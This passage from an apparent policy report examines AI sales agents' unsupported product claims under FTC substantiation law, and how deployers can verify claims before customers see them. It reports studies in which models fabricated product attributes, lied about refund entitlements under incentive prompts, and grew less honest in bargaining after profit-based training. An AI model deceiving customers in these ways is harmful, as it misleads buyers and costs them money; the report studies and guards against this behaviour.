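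Before the trial, Tannenbaum set the highest acceptable rate of unsupported product or policy claims at 1% of replies. Javo could have made 18,000 unsupported claims and still met that target. The reasonable-basis rule gives sellers no 1% allowance, though the figure may be a sensible limit for an experiment.

An average also doesn't show how often the agent repeats the same mistake. If the catalogue lacks a delivery time for one popular sofa, the agent may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. The 2,700 claims might then come from only a few hundred separate mistakes. The company could correct those more easily than 2,700 unrelated ones, but each would have misled more people before anyone noticed it.

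### Missing information and extrapolation

To decide what to fix, a deployer needs to know why the agent makes unsupported claims as well as how often. If a customer asks how much power the purifier uses and the catalogue has no figure, the agent may invent one. If a customer asks about a 40 m² room, the agent has a relevant test result but may claim more than the result supports. The deployer can solve the first problem by adding the missing figure, but more data may not solve the second, because the agent misinterpreted data it already had.

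In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions. The description of one product, a case for a Garmin Fenix 5X watch, did not mention silicone. Before sales training, the model made no claim about the case's material. After one kind of training, it wrote that the case was made from "high-quality materials". After another, it referred to the case's "soft and flexible silicone material".

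El and Zou call the silicone claim fabricated. The case may be silicone, as many watch cases are, but the model had no support for saying so. A seller could defend "high-quality materials" as puffery because it is vague, but "silicone" is an objective claim that a buyer could check, so a seller would need other evidence before publishing it.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) separated unsupported claims from false ones. They set up two simulated markets, each with ten real software tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. An AI seller agent wrote a listing of up to 300 characters for each tool, and AI buyer agents chose tools by reading the listings. Before rewriting its listing, each seller saw one genuine output from its tool, the rival listings, and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only objective was to get buyers to choose its tool more often in the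 next round. Nothing in the prompt encouraged exaggeration or called for honesty.

The researchers compared each listing with both the output the seller had seen and what the tool delivered when they ran it on 30 products or accounts. These comparisons closely match the FTC's two charges, that a claim lacks support and that it is false.

When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the listings, the final Amazon versions averaged 4.7 unsupported claims each, out of 12 types of data that a tool might provide. The average for each of the other four models was at most 0.8. The Gemini sellers listed data that their tool's output did not contain and copied the wording of the most popular rivals. Most of the researchers list Google or Google DeepMind as an affiliation, so they had little reason to make a Google model look bad.

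The other four models mostly added claims about types of data that did appear in the output they had seen. But under every model, some of the new claims were about data that the tool returned for fewer than half of the products or accounts, probably because the sellers treated one successful output as typical. The purifier agent makes the same mistake when it applies one test to every room. None of the four models removed claims in the vendors' original listings that the output contradicted, so an agent can also repeat errors that people made earlier.

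The harm to buyers depended on how much the models exaggerated. With the four models that exaggerated less, AI buyers still mostly chose tools that could answer their questions. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the Amazon listings became so alike that buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to that of random choice.

These agents wrote listings for other AI systems over many rounds of competition, so the figure of 4.7 claims per listing is weak evidence of how often a chat agent misinforms a shopper. The comparison between models is more useful because all five had the same task and the same information. Their rates of unsupported claims differed by a factor of more than five, so a deployer cannot assume that its agent makes such claims as rarely as one built on another company's model.

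### Training an agent to sell

An agent may also overstate the evidence because its developer rewarded it for making sales. El and Zou tested this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of pitches for 1,024 electronics products. Another language model played twenty customers, who each chose the pitch they preferred, and the researchers trained each model on its winning pitches. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. The researchers then used a separate 1,024 products to check whether the pitches misrepresented the product descriptions.

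Misrepresentation increased under both methods:

| Model | Before training | Trained on winning pitches | Also trained on customers' comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |

The paper's abstract describes the change from 2.28% to 2.60% as a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. That relative increase is correct, but it amounts to three or four more pitches out of 1,024. An AI grader checked the pitches three times, and in two checks the trained and untrained Llama models had the same rate, 2.54%. The abstract pairs the rise with a 6.3% increase in sales, which came from the other training method. The 6.3% figure means that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch about 56% of the time, when 50% would be a tie.

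The evidence that training increased misrepresentation is stronger than the evidence for how much it did. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated customers defined by age, income and similar traits, and misrepresentation again rose for both models under both methods. The largest increase was in Llama's rate, which rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. The prompts explicitly told the models to stay truthful, but this did not fully cancel the effect of the reward.

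Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found a larger effect in bargaining. Their AI buyers and sellers haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap, each with a private price limit. Another model scored how honestly an agent described its own limit, with 0 for outright lies, 1 for misleading but technically true statements, and 4 for full candour. Before any training for profit, five commercial and open-weight models scored between about 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew the other side's limit but the other side did not know theirs.

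The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with its own profit as the only reward. Its honesty score as a seller fell by up to 0.72 points. One version bargained so hard that the average price exceeded the most the buyer was supposed to pay.

These results concern price limits, not what a product does, and many people expect some bluffing when they haggle. Most online shops also have fixed prices. The results matter more for a company that lets its agent negotiate, because "this is the lowest price I can offer" is a statement of fact that the company knows to be true or false. The honesty scores also varied with the model that did the scoring, although a second model ranked the experiments in almost the same order.

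Training for sales does not have to produce this result. The version of Javo trained without the constraint examples did much worse on the store-policy test but sold only slightly better to simulated customers. It scored 7.13 out of 10 against 7.01 for the finished agent, a difference small enough to be chance. Teaching the agent its limits therefore did little or nothing to reduce its simulated sales performance. Tannenbaum did not try the unconstrained version on real customers, so nobody knows how many unsupported claims it would have made to them.

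Developers who tune their agents to rank well on sales benchmarks may reward making money rather than making accurate claims. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on running a simulated import business in which buyers ask factual questions and expect accurate answers. It also measures individual skills, but its leaderboard ranks the models by how much money they end up with.

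### Business incentives and direct instructions

In these studies, it is often unclear whether the agent had the correct information and ignored it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark that checks this first. Each of its 112 cases gives a customer service agent a written policy and a customer's record. In 64 of them, the policy entitles the customer to something, such as a refund to the original payment card. Before the conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question about what the customer is owed. They score it for deception only in the cases it answers correctly.

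The model then deals with a simulated customer under one of three private instructions. The neutral instruction is to handle the request accurately and according to policy. The incentive instruction states that the company is under pressure to cut refunds. The third instruction is to deny the refund while keeping the customer's trust, and it includes examples of false explanations.

The researchers tested 18 models. With the neutral instruction, none of the 16 models with published results made false claims in more than 2.1% of conversations. With the incentive, the average was about 24%, and with the instruction to deceive it was about 69%. Individual models differed enormously:

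| Model | Neutral | Incentive | Told to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 13% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 38% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2% | 53% | 86% |

The policy and the customer's record were the same in all three versions, so missing data cannot explain the increase. Most of the lies outside debt collection involved an invented policy, such as a rule that customers closing their accounts can receive only store credit. Even if a deployer gives its agent perfect information, it can still cause false claims by telling the agent what outcome the company wants. A newer model is not necessarily safer, since Gemini 3.5 Flash made false claims about three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash under the incentive.

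The incentive was strong. In the refund cases, the private note told the agent to avoid paying cash "by any means available to you in the conversation" and warned that a cash refund would count against its performance. This is close to an instruction to deceive, and a milder note might produce far fewer lies. But a purifier company could easily write something similar, such as "do whatever it takes to close the sale", without meaning any harm.

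The neutral question also covered only what the customer was owed. Some false claims concerned other matters, such as invented fees, and the model might have been mistaken about those. For 15 of the models, the researchers recalculated the rate using only conversations in which the agent never told the customer about the remedy they were owed. The average under the incentive fell from 21.9% to 14.7%, still many times the neutral rate.

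KnownLieBench covers refunds, deposits, insurance claims and similar entitlements, not product performance. A company that falsely denies a refund cannot say it lacked evidence, because the answer is in its own policy. Product claims leave more room for doubt, and an agent under pressure to sell might exploit that. It could tell a parent that the purifier should help with asthma without contradicting anything in the file. No comparable study has measured how often this happens, so the rate for product claims may be higher or lower than the rates for refunds.

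The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B to reach the company's preferred outcomes. Its rate of false claims under the incentive barely changed, from 51% to 52%. This is some evidence that commercial training doesn't always make agents less honest, but the experiment was small, and the model was already making false claims in about half of its conversations.

These causes can combine, as when a sales-trained agent has a gap in its catalogue and an instruction to reassure customers. The company deploying the agent can separate them by running the same test conversations with the missing fact added, then with the instruction removed, then with a different model, and counting the unsupported claims each time. If adding the fact removes most of these claims, the gap in the catalogue was the problem. If they disappear only when the company removes its instruction, the company caused them by giving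 it.

### Comparison with human salespeople

No published rate of unsupported claims by human shop assistants or chat staff appears to match these definitions. Tannenbaum could probably supply one. The auditors in the Javo trial read 1,000 conversations handled by the websites' own staff, but the paper gives unsupported-claim rates only for the two AI agents. The omission is unfortunate because Javo and the staff persuaded almost the same share of customers (11.26% and 11.20%) to buy, book or leave their details. A human rate would show whether replacing the staff with Javo left customers better or worse informed.

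The nearest measurements come from the sale of medicines to doctors. *The Accuracy of Drug Information From Pharmaceutical Sales Representatives* (Ziegler, Lew and Singer, 1995) analysed 106 statements from 13 presentations at a university teaching hospital. Twelve statements, or 11%, contradicted either a standard drug reference book or material the representative had quoted or handed out. With so few statements, the true rate could plausibly have been between 7% and 19%.

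In a later survey, doctors in Vancouver and Montreal filled out questionnaires after visits from sales representatives. According to *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes*, the representatives mentioned unapproved uses of a drug in 13% of visits. Like the asthma claim, promoting an unapproved use goes beyond what the regulator has accepted.

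These rates are far higher than Javo's, but they do not show that AI agents are more accurate than people. Ziegler and colleagues counted individual statements about drugs, whereas Tannenbaum's auditors counted replies. Many of those replies probably contained no product claim, and replies such as greetings or questions about the customer's budget lower an agent's rate. Drug representatives also discuss complicated products with experts, and the study dates from 1995. However, Ziegler and colleagues counted as inaccurate only statements that contradicted a source. A claim that no source supported or contradicted would have passed, so the representatives' rate might have been even higher by Tannenbaum's definition.

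A company that deploys AI sales agents remains responsible for its own violations, regardless of whether the agents or human staff are more accurate. The comparison matters more to the argument for limited liability, because if agents misinform fewer customers than the staff they replace, rules that drive companies back to human staff could leave customers worse informed.

The drug studies also suggest a way to tell innocent errors from commercial ones. *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals*, a review that covers Ziegler's 1995 study and studies from four other countries, reports that inaccurate information consistently favoured the promoted product. If mistakes were as likely to hurt a sale as to help it, the chance that all 12 inaccurate statements in Ziegler's study would help would be 1 in 4,096. A deployer could look for the same pattern in its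 agent's transcripts. An agent that overstates delivery times about as often as it understates them probably has bad data. If almost every error makes the product sound faster, cheaper or more effective, the company should check how it trained and instructed the agent.

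## Grounding and verification duties for deployers

A deployer can find a pattern of flattering errors in old transcripts, but only after customers have read the answers. To prevent the next error, the deployer has to check claims after the agent drafts them and before they appear on the screen. The FTC's 1984 policy statement does not describe a system for doing this, but most of the system's parts follow from the reasonable-basis rule. The left column of the table contains existing law or official advice, and the right column contains inferences from it.

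| Law or official advice | What a deployer can infer |
|---|---|
| The seller must possess a reasonable basis before making a claim | Keep a dated substantiation file |
| The seller must rely on that basis | Have the agent retrieve evidence from the file and answer from it |
| The duty covers every objective claim, express or implied | Split each draft answer into separate claims |
| The evidence must support the claim the customer receives | Run an entailment check on each claim |
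| The support must exist before the claim reaches the customer | Send, rewrite, decline or pass the question to a person |
| The CMA advises businesses to test and monitor agents and fix problems quickly | Sample conversations, keep logs and contact misinformed customers |

### Building the substantiation file

The file needs an entry for each claim the seller can support. The entry for the purifier's smoke test might contain:

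- the claim: it removes 95% of smoke particles in 30 minutes;
- the evidence: the test report, its date, the laboratory and the model tested;
- the limits: a 20 m² room, the fan at full speed, and particles but not gases;
- the expiry date: two years after the test, or sooner if the company changes the fan or filter.

The 1984 statement sets no expiry dates for evidence, but a test of last year's filter may show little about this year's model. The company should also record when it added each entry and keep the old version of any entry it corrects, because evidence counts only if the seller had it before the claim was made.

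The type of evidence has to fit the claim. In its answers to advertisers' questions, the FTC gives the example of "Two out of three doctors recommend ABC Pain Reliever". That claim needs a reliable survey of doctors, and a laboratory test of the pain reliever would not support it.

Entries about what the company hasn't tested are almost as useful as entries about tests. If the file records that the company has never studied its air purifier's effect on asthma, the agent can tell that to a parent who asks. Without that entry, a search for "asthma" finds nothing, and the agent may make up an answer.

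A company gains very little by copying its product catalogue into the file. If the catalogue repeats a manufacturer's unsupported claim about asthma, the agent's answer will pass an entailment check every time, but the seller's only support for it will still be the manufacturer's assertion.

The FTC addressed the problem of sellers repeating manufacturers' unsupported claims long before AI sales agents existed. Its *Advertising and Marketing on the Internet* advises catalogue sellers to ask manufacturers for proof instead of repeating what they say, and to be especially wary of health promises, extravagant performance claims and earnings guarantees. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Warns Retailers to Police Their Products' Deceptive Concussion Prevention Claims* reports that the FTC told retailers to check their websites for unsupported claims that products protect against concussion, and said it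 would look again within 90 days.

Kelley Drye's *FTC Asks (Too?) Much of Retailers* objects that the FTC gave retailers little idea of what evidence would be enough. A settlement over mouthguards required "competent and reliable scientific evidence" without elaborating, and dental experts disagreed about the evidence. The complaint is fair when a retailer has to judge a manufacturer's study. It is weaker when the manufacturer supplies no study, because the retailer needs no scientific training to leave the claim out of the file.

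### Retrieving the evidence

The company can rely on the file only if the agent's answers come from it. The system searches the file and gives the model the relevant entries along with the customer's question. The search can miss the right entry, for example if a parent writes "wheezing" and the entry is about asthma. A company with a few products can avoid this by giving the model the whole file every time, but a shop with 10,000 products cannot.

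In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without a reference text containing the information needed to answer, and found that the text consistently improved their answers. When all the models had the text, a small open-weight model wrote about little-known people about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. A deployer may therefore gain more from improving an agent's reference material than from using a larger model.

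But models still add claims that their sources do not contain. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, let Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini search for evidence up to three times before answering general-knowledge questions. Depending on the model and the questions, only 56% to 76% of the answers were free of unsupported claims. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

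Telling a chatbot to keep to its sources may not reduce hallucinations much. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) compared five designs for a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on their legal rights. The basic version retrieved legal documents and still produced 0.82 hallucinations per reply. Instructing it to keep to the documents and avoid speculation lowered the figure only to 0.77. The figure fell to 0.45 when the researchers added a step that criticised and revised each draft.

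### Splitting a draft into claims

An agent might write, "Great choice! It uses 35 watts, removed 95% of smoke particles in half an hour in a 20 m² room, and should help your son's asthma." The praise needs no evidence, but the second sentence contains three objective claims. If the system judged the reply as a whole, it could approve the unsupported asthma claim because the other two are sound.

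Splitting can also separate a claim from its conditions. "It removed 95% of smoke particles" and "the room was 20 m²" both follow from the test report, but the first is misleading without the second. Each claim should therefore keep the room size, time and fan setting it depends on. The system also has to add any claim the customer is likely to infer from the reply, even if no sentence states it.

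Verifying different kinds of claims requires different records. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tested eight mid-sized open-weight models serving artificial customers in a simulated shop with 10,000 products. After each conversation, a language model extracted the agent's claims and sorted them into three types. Software checked claims about actions, such as "I've added it to your basket", against a log of what the agent had done, and claims about prices, stock and totals against the catalogue and the basket. Only claims about a product's attributes went to a language model, which compared them with the catalogue entry.

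| Type of claim | Error rate across the eight agents |
|---|---|
| Numbers, such as prices and stock | 1.1% to 4.5% |
| Actions the agent said it had taken | 5.0% to 15.8% |
| Product attributes | 5.0% to 25.2% |

All eight agents made more errors about attributes than about numbers. Attributes are also harder to check. When a second language model rescored conversations from two of the agents, it gave overall accuracy scores that were about five percentage points lower on average. That gap is about as large as the best agents' error rate on attributes, and nobody had compared either model's judgments with human ones. A deployer should use ordinary software to check claims that only have to match a database, and use a language model only for the rest.

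In the Indian comparison of five chatbot designs, the best one divided the work among several specialised roles and produced 0.42 hallucinations per reply. The design that split its draft into claims and verified each one produced 0.59, which was better than the basic version but worse than the one that revised the whole draft. All five used the small Llama 3.1 8B model, so a stronger checker might change the order.

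### The entailment check

An entailment check tests whether a claim follows from the seller's substantiation file, contradicts it, or does neither. A claim that does neither fails the reasonable-basis rule, as a contradicted claim does, because the seller has no support for it.

Many hallucination detection tools use a narrower definition. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes instructions to label an answer a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference answer, contradicts itself or gets a specific, verifiable detail wrong. A claim that is absent from the reference does not count. This makes sense for general-knowledge questions, where an answer can be right without appearing in the reference. But a tool that followed these instructions would probably approve "should help with asthma" if the file did not mention asthma.

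The scoring method in *Contextually Aware E-Commerce Product Question Answering using RAG* (2025) is closer to the law. If the product data cannot answer a question, the method counts "I don't know" as correct and any factual answer as a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. It also records when the agent says "I don't know" although the data contained the answer, so a developer cannot get a good score by making the agent refuse every question.

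The checker has to be fast, since customers won't wait long for a reply. Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models, one with 184 million parameters, scored claims at least as well as large language models while using less than a hundredth of the computing power.

Accuracy is a bigger problem than speed. Anaokar and colleagues had people review their detector's findings in 115 conversations between the chatbot and legal experts. The detector found 81% or 94% of the hallucinations, depending on the model behind it, but only about 54% of the passages it flagged were hallucinations. Two older detectors found at least 97%, but about 70% of their flags were false alarms. They flagged suggestions, questions and polite remarks, which is another reason to pick out the objective claims before checking for hallucinations.

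### Send, rewrite, decline or pass on

The agent can send a claim that passes the check. If a claim goes slightly beyond the evidence, the agent can rewrite it, but the new version needs its own check. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that using a language model to repair filtered text brings back the risk of fabrication. If the file contains nothing relevant, the agent should say so.

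Passing a customer's question to an employee helps only if the employee can get information the agent can't, such as an unfiled test report from an engineer. Otherwise, an employee who tells a parent that an air purifier should help with asthma is making the same unsupported claim the agent would have made.

The FTC uses the six factors in its 1984 statement to decide how much evidence a claim needs. A deployer can reasonably use the same factors to decide how much freedom to give its agent, although the FTC has not said so. A wrong figure for a product's noise level does little harm, a correct one helps the customer choose, and measuring noise is cheap, so the agent can answer in its own words as long as the file contains a measurement. A false health or safety claim can do serious harm, and experts expect much stronger evidence. According to Covington's *FTC issues new guidance on health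 related claims* (2023), the FTC generally expects randomised, controlled trials in people for claims about health benefits. On health and safety, the agent should use only approved wording or admit it has no evidence.

Earnings claims would matter if the company also recruited people to resell its purifiers. The FTC's Business Opportunity Rule requires covered sellers to give prospective buyers the substantiation for any earnings claim before the sale, and to keep records. An agent that improvises a monthly income figure in a chat would not meet that requirement. The agent should instead decline to give a figure and provide the company's written disclosure.

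Suppose the purifier seller's file contains the smoke test, an engineer's calculation for larger rooms, and entries recording the lack of comparative studies and asthma research. The four original statements would then fare as follows:

| Draft statement | Result of the check | What the customer reads |
|---|---|---|
| It removed 95% of smoke particles in 30 minutes in a 20 m² room | Supported by the test | The draft, unchanged |
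| It works as well in a 40 m² room | Contradicted by the calculation | "We calculate that it would need about an hour in a room that size, if the air mixes evenly." |
| "Studies show" it is the best purifier | No support | "We have tested it for smoke, but we haven't compared it with other brands." |
| It should help a child's asthma | No support | "We have no evidence that this purifier helps with asthma." |

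The last three answers are less likely to produce a sale than the drafts were. A company that trains its agent on sales should expect the training to make the agent less likely to give these answers, and should check whether it still gives them after each update.

### How many errors get through

A checker makes two kinds of mistake, and the number of each depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose the agent makes *N* statements and a share *r* are unsupported. The checker catches a share *c* of those and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the sound ones. Then

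unsupported statements that reach customers = *N* × *r* × (1 − *c*)

sound statements blocked = *N* × (1 − *r*) × *f*

If 500 of 100,000 statements (0.5%) are unsupported, a checker that catches 90% of them blocks 450 and misses 50. If it also has a 2% false-alarm rate, it blocks 1,990 of the 99,500 supported statements, so only 18% of the 2,440 statements it blocks are unsupported.

If the agent were less accurate, a much larger share of the statements the same checker blocks would be unsupported. For example, if 10% of the agent's statements were unsupported, 83% of the blocked ones would be unsupported. Anaokar and colleagues measured the 54% on a chatbot with about four hallucinations per conversation, so a deployer with a more accurate agent should expect a larger share of false alarms from a similar checker.

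The seller can make the checker stricter for some subjects than for others. If *q* is the probability that a claim is unsupported, *L* is the cost of sending an unsupported claim and *B* is the cost of blocking a sound one, blocking is worthwhile when

*q* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If blocking a correct answer costs $1 and giving a wrong noise figure costs $9, the system should block a noise claim when *q*, the probability that it is wrong, exceeds 10%. If a wrong answer about asthma costs $199, the threshold falls to 0.5%. These thresholds only determine what the checker blocks, and an unsupported claim that gets through still lacks substantiation.

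To find out how many errors remain, the company has to have people read a sample of conversations. As in testing before release, *n* replies without an unsupported claim give a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate, so the company needs about 3,000 clean replies to show that the rate is below 0.1%. If reviewers find one unsupported claim, the company needs about 4,700 replies, and if they find two, about 6,300. These numbers assume that reviewers notice every unsupported claim. If they miss a fifth of them, 3,000 clean replies show only that the rate is below 0.125%.

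A good overall result can also hide a lack of evidence about the riskiest questions. If only 30 of the 3,000 replies concern asthma, the upper limit on the error rate for asthma is about 10%. The company should sample health questions separately and more heavily, adding simulated conversations if real customers don't ask enough of them.

### Conformal factuality

Some researchers offer a statistical guarantee for an agent's future answers. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the method, which deletes the least certain claims from each answer. For a sales agent, it would work like this:

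1. The company collects *n* typical questions and the agent's answers, splits the answers into claims, and has people mark which ones the file supports.
2. A checker scores every claim by how likely it is to be supported.
3. For each answer, the company finds the lowest cutoff that would remove all the unsupported claims.
4. It sorts the *n* cutoffs from lowest to highest and picks number *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the error rate it will accept.
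5. In live conversations, the system deletes every claim that scores below the chosen cutoff.

The guarantee is

probability that every remaining claim in an answer is supported ≥ 1 − *α*

With 99 questions and an accepted error rate of 5%, *k* is 95. If a new question resembles the other 99, the cutoff its answer needs is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so the 95th cutoff has a 95% chance of being high enough. The guarantee holds even with a poor checker, but a poor checker raises the cutoff, which deletes more sound claims.

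In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests on GPT-4, the method raised the share of entirely correct answers from 30% to 80% for biographies and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims.

A 95% guarantee is weak for a sales agent because it allows 5,000 of every 100,000 answers to contain an unsupported claim. Javo's replies had no such guarantee, yet Tannenbaum's auditors found unsupported claims in only 0.15% of them. A 99.9% guarantee would require at least 999 labelled answers, and with exactly 999 the company would have to use the highest cutoff.

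The guarantee is also an average over all questions. Suppose 90% of customers ask about filters and delivery, and 99% of the answers they get are free of unsupported claims. The other 10% ask about health, and only 59% of the answers they get are free of unsupported claims. The overall figure is 95%, but a parent who asks about asthma has a 41% chance of receiving an unsupported claim.

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found that filtered answers were substantially less reliable on subjects that had probably been rare in the model's training data. It also showed how to give separate guarantees for different groups of questions. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) similarly varies the cutoff with features of the question instead of using the same one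 for every question. A deployer could use either method to guard against unreliable answers to health questions, if it has enough labelled examples of such questions.

Cherian and colleagues also proposed lowering the guarantee when filtering would delete too much. For a question about the shingles vaccine, filtering at a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while filtering at 63% kept almost all of it. A lower guarantee might suit a research assistant that reports the percentage to its user. It would be a mistake for a seller, because health claims need more certainty than other claims.

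Filtering can cause a severe loss of useful answers. When Rehman and Yeh set a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% of the filtered answers contained no unsupported claims. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left between 49% and 90% of the answers empty, and an empty answer counts as fully supported. Part of the loss probably came from using only 30 calibration questions, because with so few the formula selects the 30th cutoff, which is the strictest.

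Their scores also measured how similar a claim was to the retrieved text and the question. Similarity would be a poor guide for a purifier, because "works as well in a 40 m² room" is very similar to a test report about a 20 m² room that doesn't support it. Scores from an entailment check would be better.

The guarantee can fail when the new questions or answers differ from the ones the company used to set the cutoff. This might happen if the company launches a purifier with a different filter, or if a wildfire brings thousands of worried parents to the website. Chen and colleagues set cutoffs using claims written by GPT-4 and then applied them to answers from other models. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, particularly for mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the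 calibration data brought the share back up to the target but produced many more empty answers.

Even a change in technical settings can make a reliability guarantee fail. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested a related guarantee on multiple-choice questions, that the set of answers a system returns will include the right one 90% of the time. They kept the models and questions the same but changed the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answer, and the numerical precision, which operators often lower to save memory. In one setup, the sets included the right answer 90% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. With mismatched settings, the average fell to 64% and the worst case to 51%. Other mismatches did little harm, so a company can't predict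 the effect without testing.

### Testing, human review and correction

The CMA's guidance is the most direct official advice on running these agents. It tells businesses to consider what data an agent needs and how to instruct it so that it does not mislead customers by what it says or leaves out. Businesses should test the agent before deployment, for instance by comparing two versions or testing individual functions, and use the results to improve it. After deployment, they should regularly check that it gives the right results and complies with consumer law.

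The guidance also calls for a "human in the loop" who actively checks the agent's decisions. In the CMA's example of an agent that answers customer queries, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the agent's responses, along with complaints and feedback. This suggests that a human doesn't have to approve every message before it is sent, although the requirement could be read literally that way. Such approval would make instant replies impossible. Reading a sample of transcripts each week would probably fit the CMA's example, but the CMA sets no sample size or timetable.

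If the agent keeps giving customers wrong information about a product's features, the CMA expects the business to refine its instructions or workflows quickly, especially when the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. The law firm Lewis Silkin adds that the CMA's accompanying research stresses clear boundaries and effective ways to override an agent.

The Javo trial had such rules. Tannenbaum's team monitored each website weekly and paused the agent if unauthorised offers exceeded 0.1% of conversations, if complaints exceeded three times their previous level, or if a reviewer judged that a single incident risked serious harm. Even with weekly monitoring, a wrong answer to a question that 1% of customers asked would have reached about 200 people between reviews, because Javo held about 20,000 conversations a week across its 100 websites. A company could search its transcripts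 daily for words like "asthma" at little cost.

A transcript is not enough to investigate an error. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde examined which questions an evaluator could settle from different records. A transcript with the agent's tool calls could not verify claims about prices, stock or product attributes, because the evaluator also needed the catalogue. A deployer should therefore save, for each reply:

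- the conversation and the agent's draft;
- the file entries it retrieved, in the version that existed at the time;
- the result of each check;
- the model version, settings and instructions.

The company can use these records to work out whether the file, the search, the model or the checker failed. They also show what evidence the company had when the agent made the claim. Since customers may mention a child's illness, the company should restrict access to the records and delete them when it no longer needs them.

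Correcting the agent does not help customers who have already read the wrong answer. The 1984 statement does not require deployers to notify them, but an FTC rule on mail, telephone and online orders offers a model. According to the FTC's guide, a seller needs a reasonable basis for any shipping time it promises. If it cannot ship on time, it must tell the customer about the delay and the right to cancel. For longer delays, it must get the customer's consent or refund the money without being asked. This rule already covers an agent's promise of delivery by a certain date.

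A seller could likewise offer refunds to customers who read the asthma claim. To find them all, it would have to search the agent's conversations by meaning as well as by wording, because the agent may have phrased the claim differently each time. The seller can't reach visitors who left no contact details, but most of them bought nothing.

### Contracts with vendors

According to the CMA, a business that buys its agent from another company may break the law if it does not check that the agent has been trained properly. The CMA suggests using its guidance as a basis for discussion with the supplier, though the guidance contains no model contract.

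The most important contract term is advance notice of changes. A vendor may replace a model, lower its numerical precision or adjust its temperature without seeing the change as relevant to advertising law. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that such settings can undo a reliability guarantee even when the model is the same. The contract should also let the deployer keep a fixed version while it tests the new one, as Tannenbaum did with GPT-5.2 during the Javo trial.

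The deployer also needs access to complete logs and the power to switch the agent off immediately. If the vendor advertises an error rate, the contract should define what counts as an error. A vendor that counts only contradicted claims could truthfully report a low rate for an agent that often makes claims with no support. The deployer may want the vendor to compensate it for losses the vendor causes, but the deployer would still be responsible to regulators and customers.

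Vendors also have reasons to ask sellers for promises. In the same internet guide, the FTC says that advertising agencies and website designers must review the evidence behind the claims they help make, and "may not simply rely on an advertiser's assurance". A vendor that writes a seller's instructions or product descriptions does similar work, so it would be sensible for the vendor to ask for the test reports instead of accepting a clause in which the seller promises to have them.

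### What checking costs

Tannenbaum's figures allow a rough estimate. A conversation with Javo cost $0.06, including monitoring, and a conversation with a human employee cost $3.40. Suppose the 100,000 statements in the earlier example came from 25,000 conversations:

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Agent without the additional check | $1,500 |
| Additional check | $3,800 |
| Passing all 2,440 blocked statements to employees | $8,300 |
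| Employees handling every conversation | $85,000 |

The second figure is based on the assumption that the check uses about 2.5 times as many tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) as the agent itself, which was roughly the overhead of the detector that Anaokar and colleagues built. A small entailment model would be far cheaper. Even with the expensive check, the whole system costs about a sixth as much as human staff.

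The check and the handovers cost about $12,100 and stop 450 unsupported claims, or about $27 per claim. If one conversation in nine ends in a sale, roughly the rate in the Javo trial, the cost is about $240 for each buyer who would otherwise have been misled. That is slightly less than the $300 price of the purifier, so the full procedure is only just worthwhile for this product. For a $10 phone case, it would cost far more than the buyers could lose.

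Most of that money pays employees to handle false alarms. If the agent can rewrite or confirm three-quarters of the blocked statements itself, the handovers cost about $2,100 instead of $8,300. The company can also write approved answers to its most common questions, so that each answer needs checking only once. For the phone case, it could let the agent state the facts in the file and decline to answer anything else.

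The work of building the file depends on the size of the business. The purifier company could probably write one for its few devices in a week. An online marketplace with millions of products cannot test them all, but it can require manufacturers to submit evidence for health, safety and performance claims, and withhold unsupported claims from its agent. The agent would then be unable to answer some questions that the manufacturer could have answered truthfully, but manufacturers would have a reason to submit evidence for any benefit they want it to mention.

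## How a violation would be found, proved and punished

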